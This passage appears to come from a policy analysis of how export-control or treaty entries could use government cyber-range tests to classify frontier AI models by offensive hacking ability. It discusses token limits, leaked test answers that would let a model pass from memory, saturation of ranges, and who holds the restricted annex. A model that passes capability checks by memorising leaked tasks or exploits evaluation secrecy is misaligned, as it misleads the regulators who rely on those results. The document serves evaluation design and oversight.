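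The entry would also have to set a token limit for each attempt. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. A fixed limit makes results comparable, but it understates what an attacker with a larger budget could do. In its narrower set of tasks, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens, because without the cap the newest models succeed so often that its measure stops working.

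A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded 6 times, up from 3 for the earlier version. A classification should therefore apply to a particular version, and a developer should have to repeat the test after further training.

Much of the general design of The Last Ones is public. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) says that the 32 steps form nine milestones, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* adds that the network has about 20 machines. These details show the scale of the test without revealing which flaws the network has or how to exploit them. The descriptions disagree about the goal. AISI describes the attack as ending in a full takeover of the network, while *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* says the goal is to take data from a protected database. Drafters of a legal entry would have to choose one goal.

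Even a careful test can measure the wrong thing. The first version of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Success can also mislead, because none of the simulated networks had people defending them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's Peter Haigh as saying that the December result was not proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

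### Leaks and replacement tests

If a test's tasks and answers get into training data, a model can pass from memory. The entry would then cover models that lack the general ability. For network attacks, the leaked material would also teach models something dangerous. The fourth draft would cause this leak because it would put the task list on the web, where developers collect training text.

Testers can check for leaks by keeping a second set of questions that they never publish. Suppose a model scores 85% on the public questions and 65% on 122 private ones of the same difficulty. A 20-point gap would rarely occur by chance, so the testers should suspect that the model has seen the public set.

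An unpublished range can leak through the test. If the developer's computers run the model, the developer may be able to read everything the model sees and does. Song and colleagues recommend double-blind testing, which would hide the range from the developer. The 2026 edition says that secure methods are possible but that few testers have used them. Hashed answers, as in Hashmarks, would not help much, because the network itself needs to be hidden.

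A test may also become too easy. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* had already suggested that ranges without active defenders might soon stop distinguishing between the best models, and recommended adding them.

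An easy test can still work for a control entry, because the entry only has to separate models that pass from models that fail. Similarly, a 300 km threshold for missiles still covers one that flies 3,000 km. A test that every new model passes doesn't help researchers rank those models, but it becomes a problem for a regulator only when the entry starts to cover ordinary products that nobody wants to license. The government then has to raise the threshold, as it would for computers.

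It may have to do so often. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that leading models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, during the 20 months that governments took to adopt the Novichok amendment, it would grow by a factor of

2^(20 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 19

AISI does not present the trend as a forecast, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded it. A treaty that named a particular range would probably be out of date before it took effect.

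The third draft could avoid this by referring to "the range that the institute currently designates". But the institute could then change which models need a licence by choosing an easier or harder range, and no one outside would see what had changed. One safeguard would be to run the same group of older models on the old and new ranges and set the new pass mark so that the same models pass. If the government also wanted to raise the threshold, it could do so separately and in public.

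Publishing a range after regulators retire it would let outsiders check old decisions, and would be reasonable if the flaws in it had become rare. But The Last Ones represents a weakly defended network, and many real networks will stay weakly defended for years, so its solution could remain useful to attackers long after the range is retired.

### Who would hold the restricted annex

For the third draft, the restricted annex would contain the range, the scoring rules, the elicitation method and the records of past tests. In Britain, AISI would be the obvious body to hold it, since it already tests some models before release. Other organisations would also know some of the contents, because the American security company SpecterOps helped build Zero Energy and the NCSC helped review the design.

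A developer could send its model to AISI and receive a yes or no with a short reason. It would get the answer only after training the model, which is late if the answer affects whether it can sell the product. A public practice range of similar difficulty would give earlier warning. The developer would also need the right to a second test by someone else, because that would be its only way to challenge an unpublished test.

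Sharing a range among governments means that at least one more party holds it. Besides the usual risk of leaks, a government that received the range for inspections could use it to train its own attack models.

Members of a treaty could instead agree on a public specification for the size of the network, its defences, the human time and the pass mark, and let each member build its own range. To compare the ranges, every member would test the same few older models. If a government built an unusually easy range so that more foreign products needed a licence, its results for those models would differ from everyone else's. The comparison would not reveal every kind of bias, but no member would have to give its range to another.

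Different people need different parts of the annex. Inspectors need the range and the scoring rules, but the elicitation method is needed only by the people running the test and, when a model fails, by a reviewer. The record of a successful attempt is probably the most sensitive item, since it contains a complete solution and may show how the testers obtained it. The institute could restrict access to that record more tightly and destroy it after the appeal period ends.
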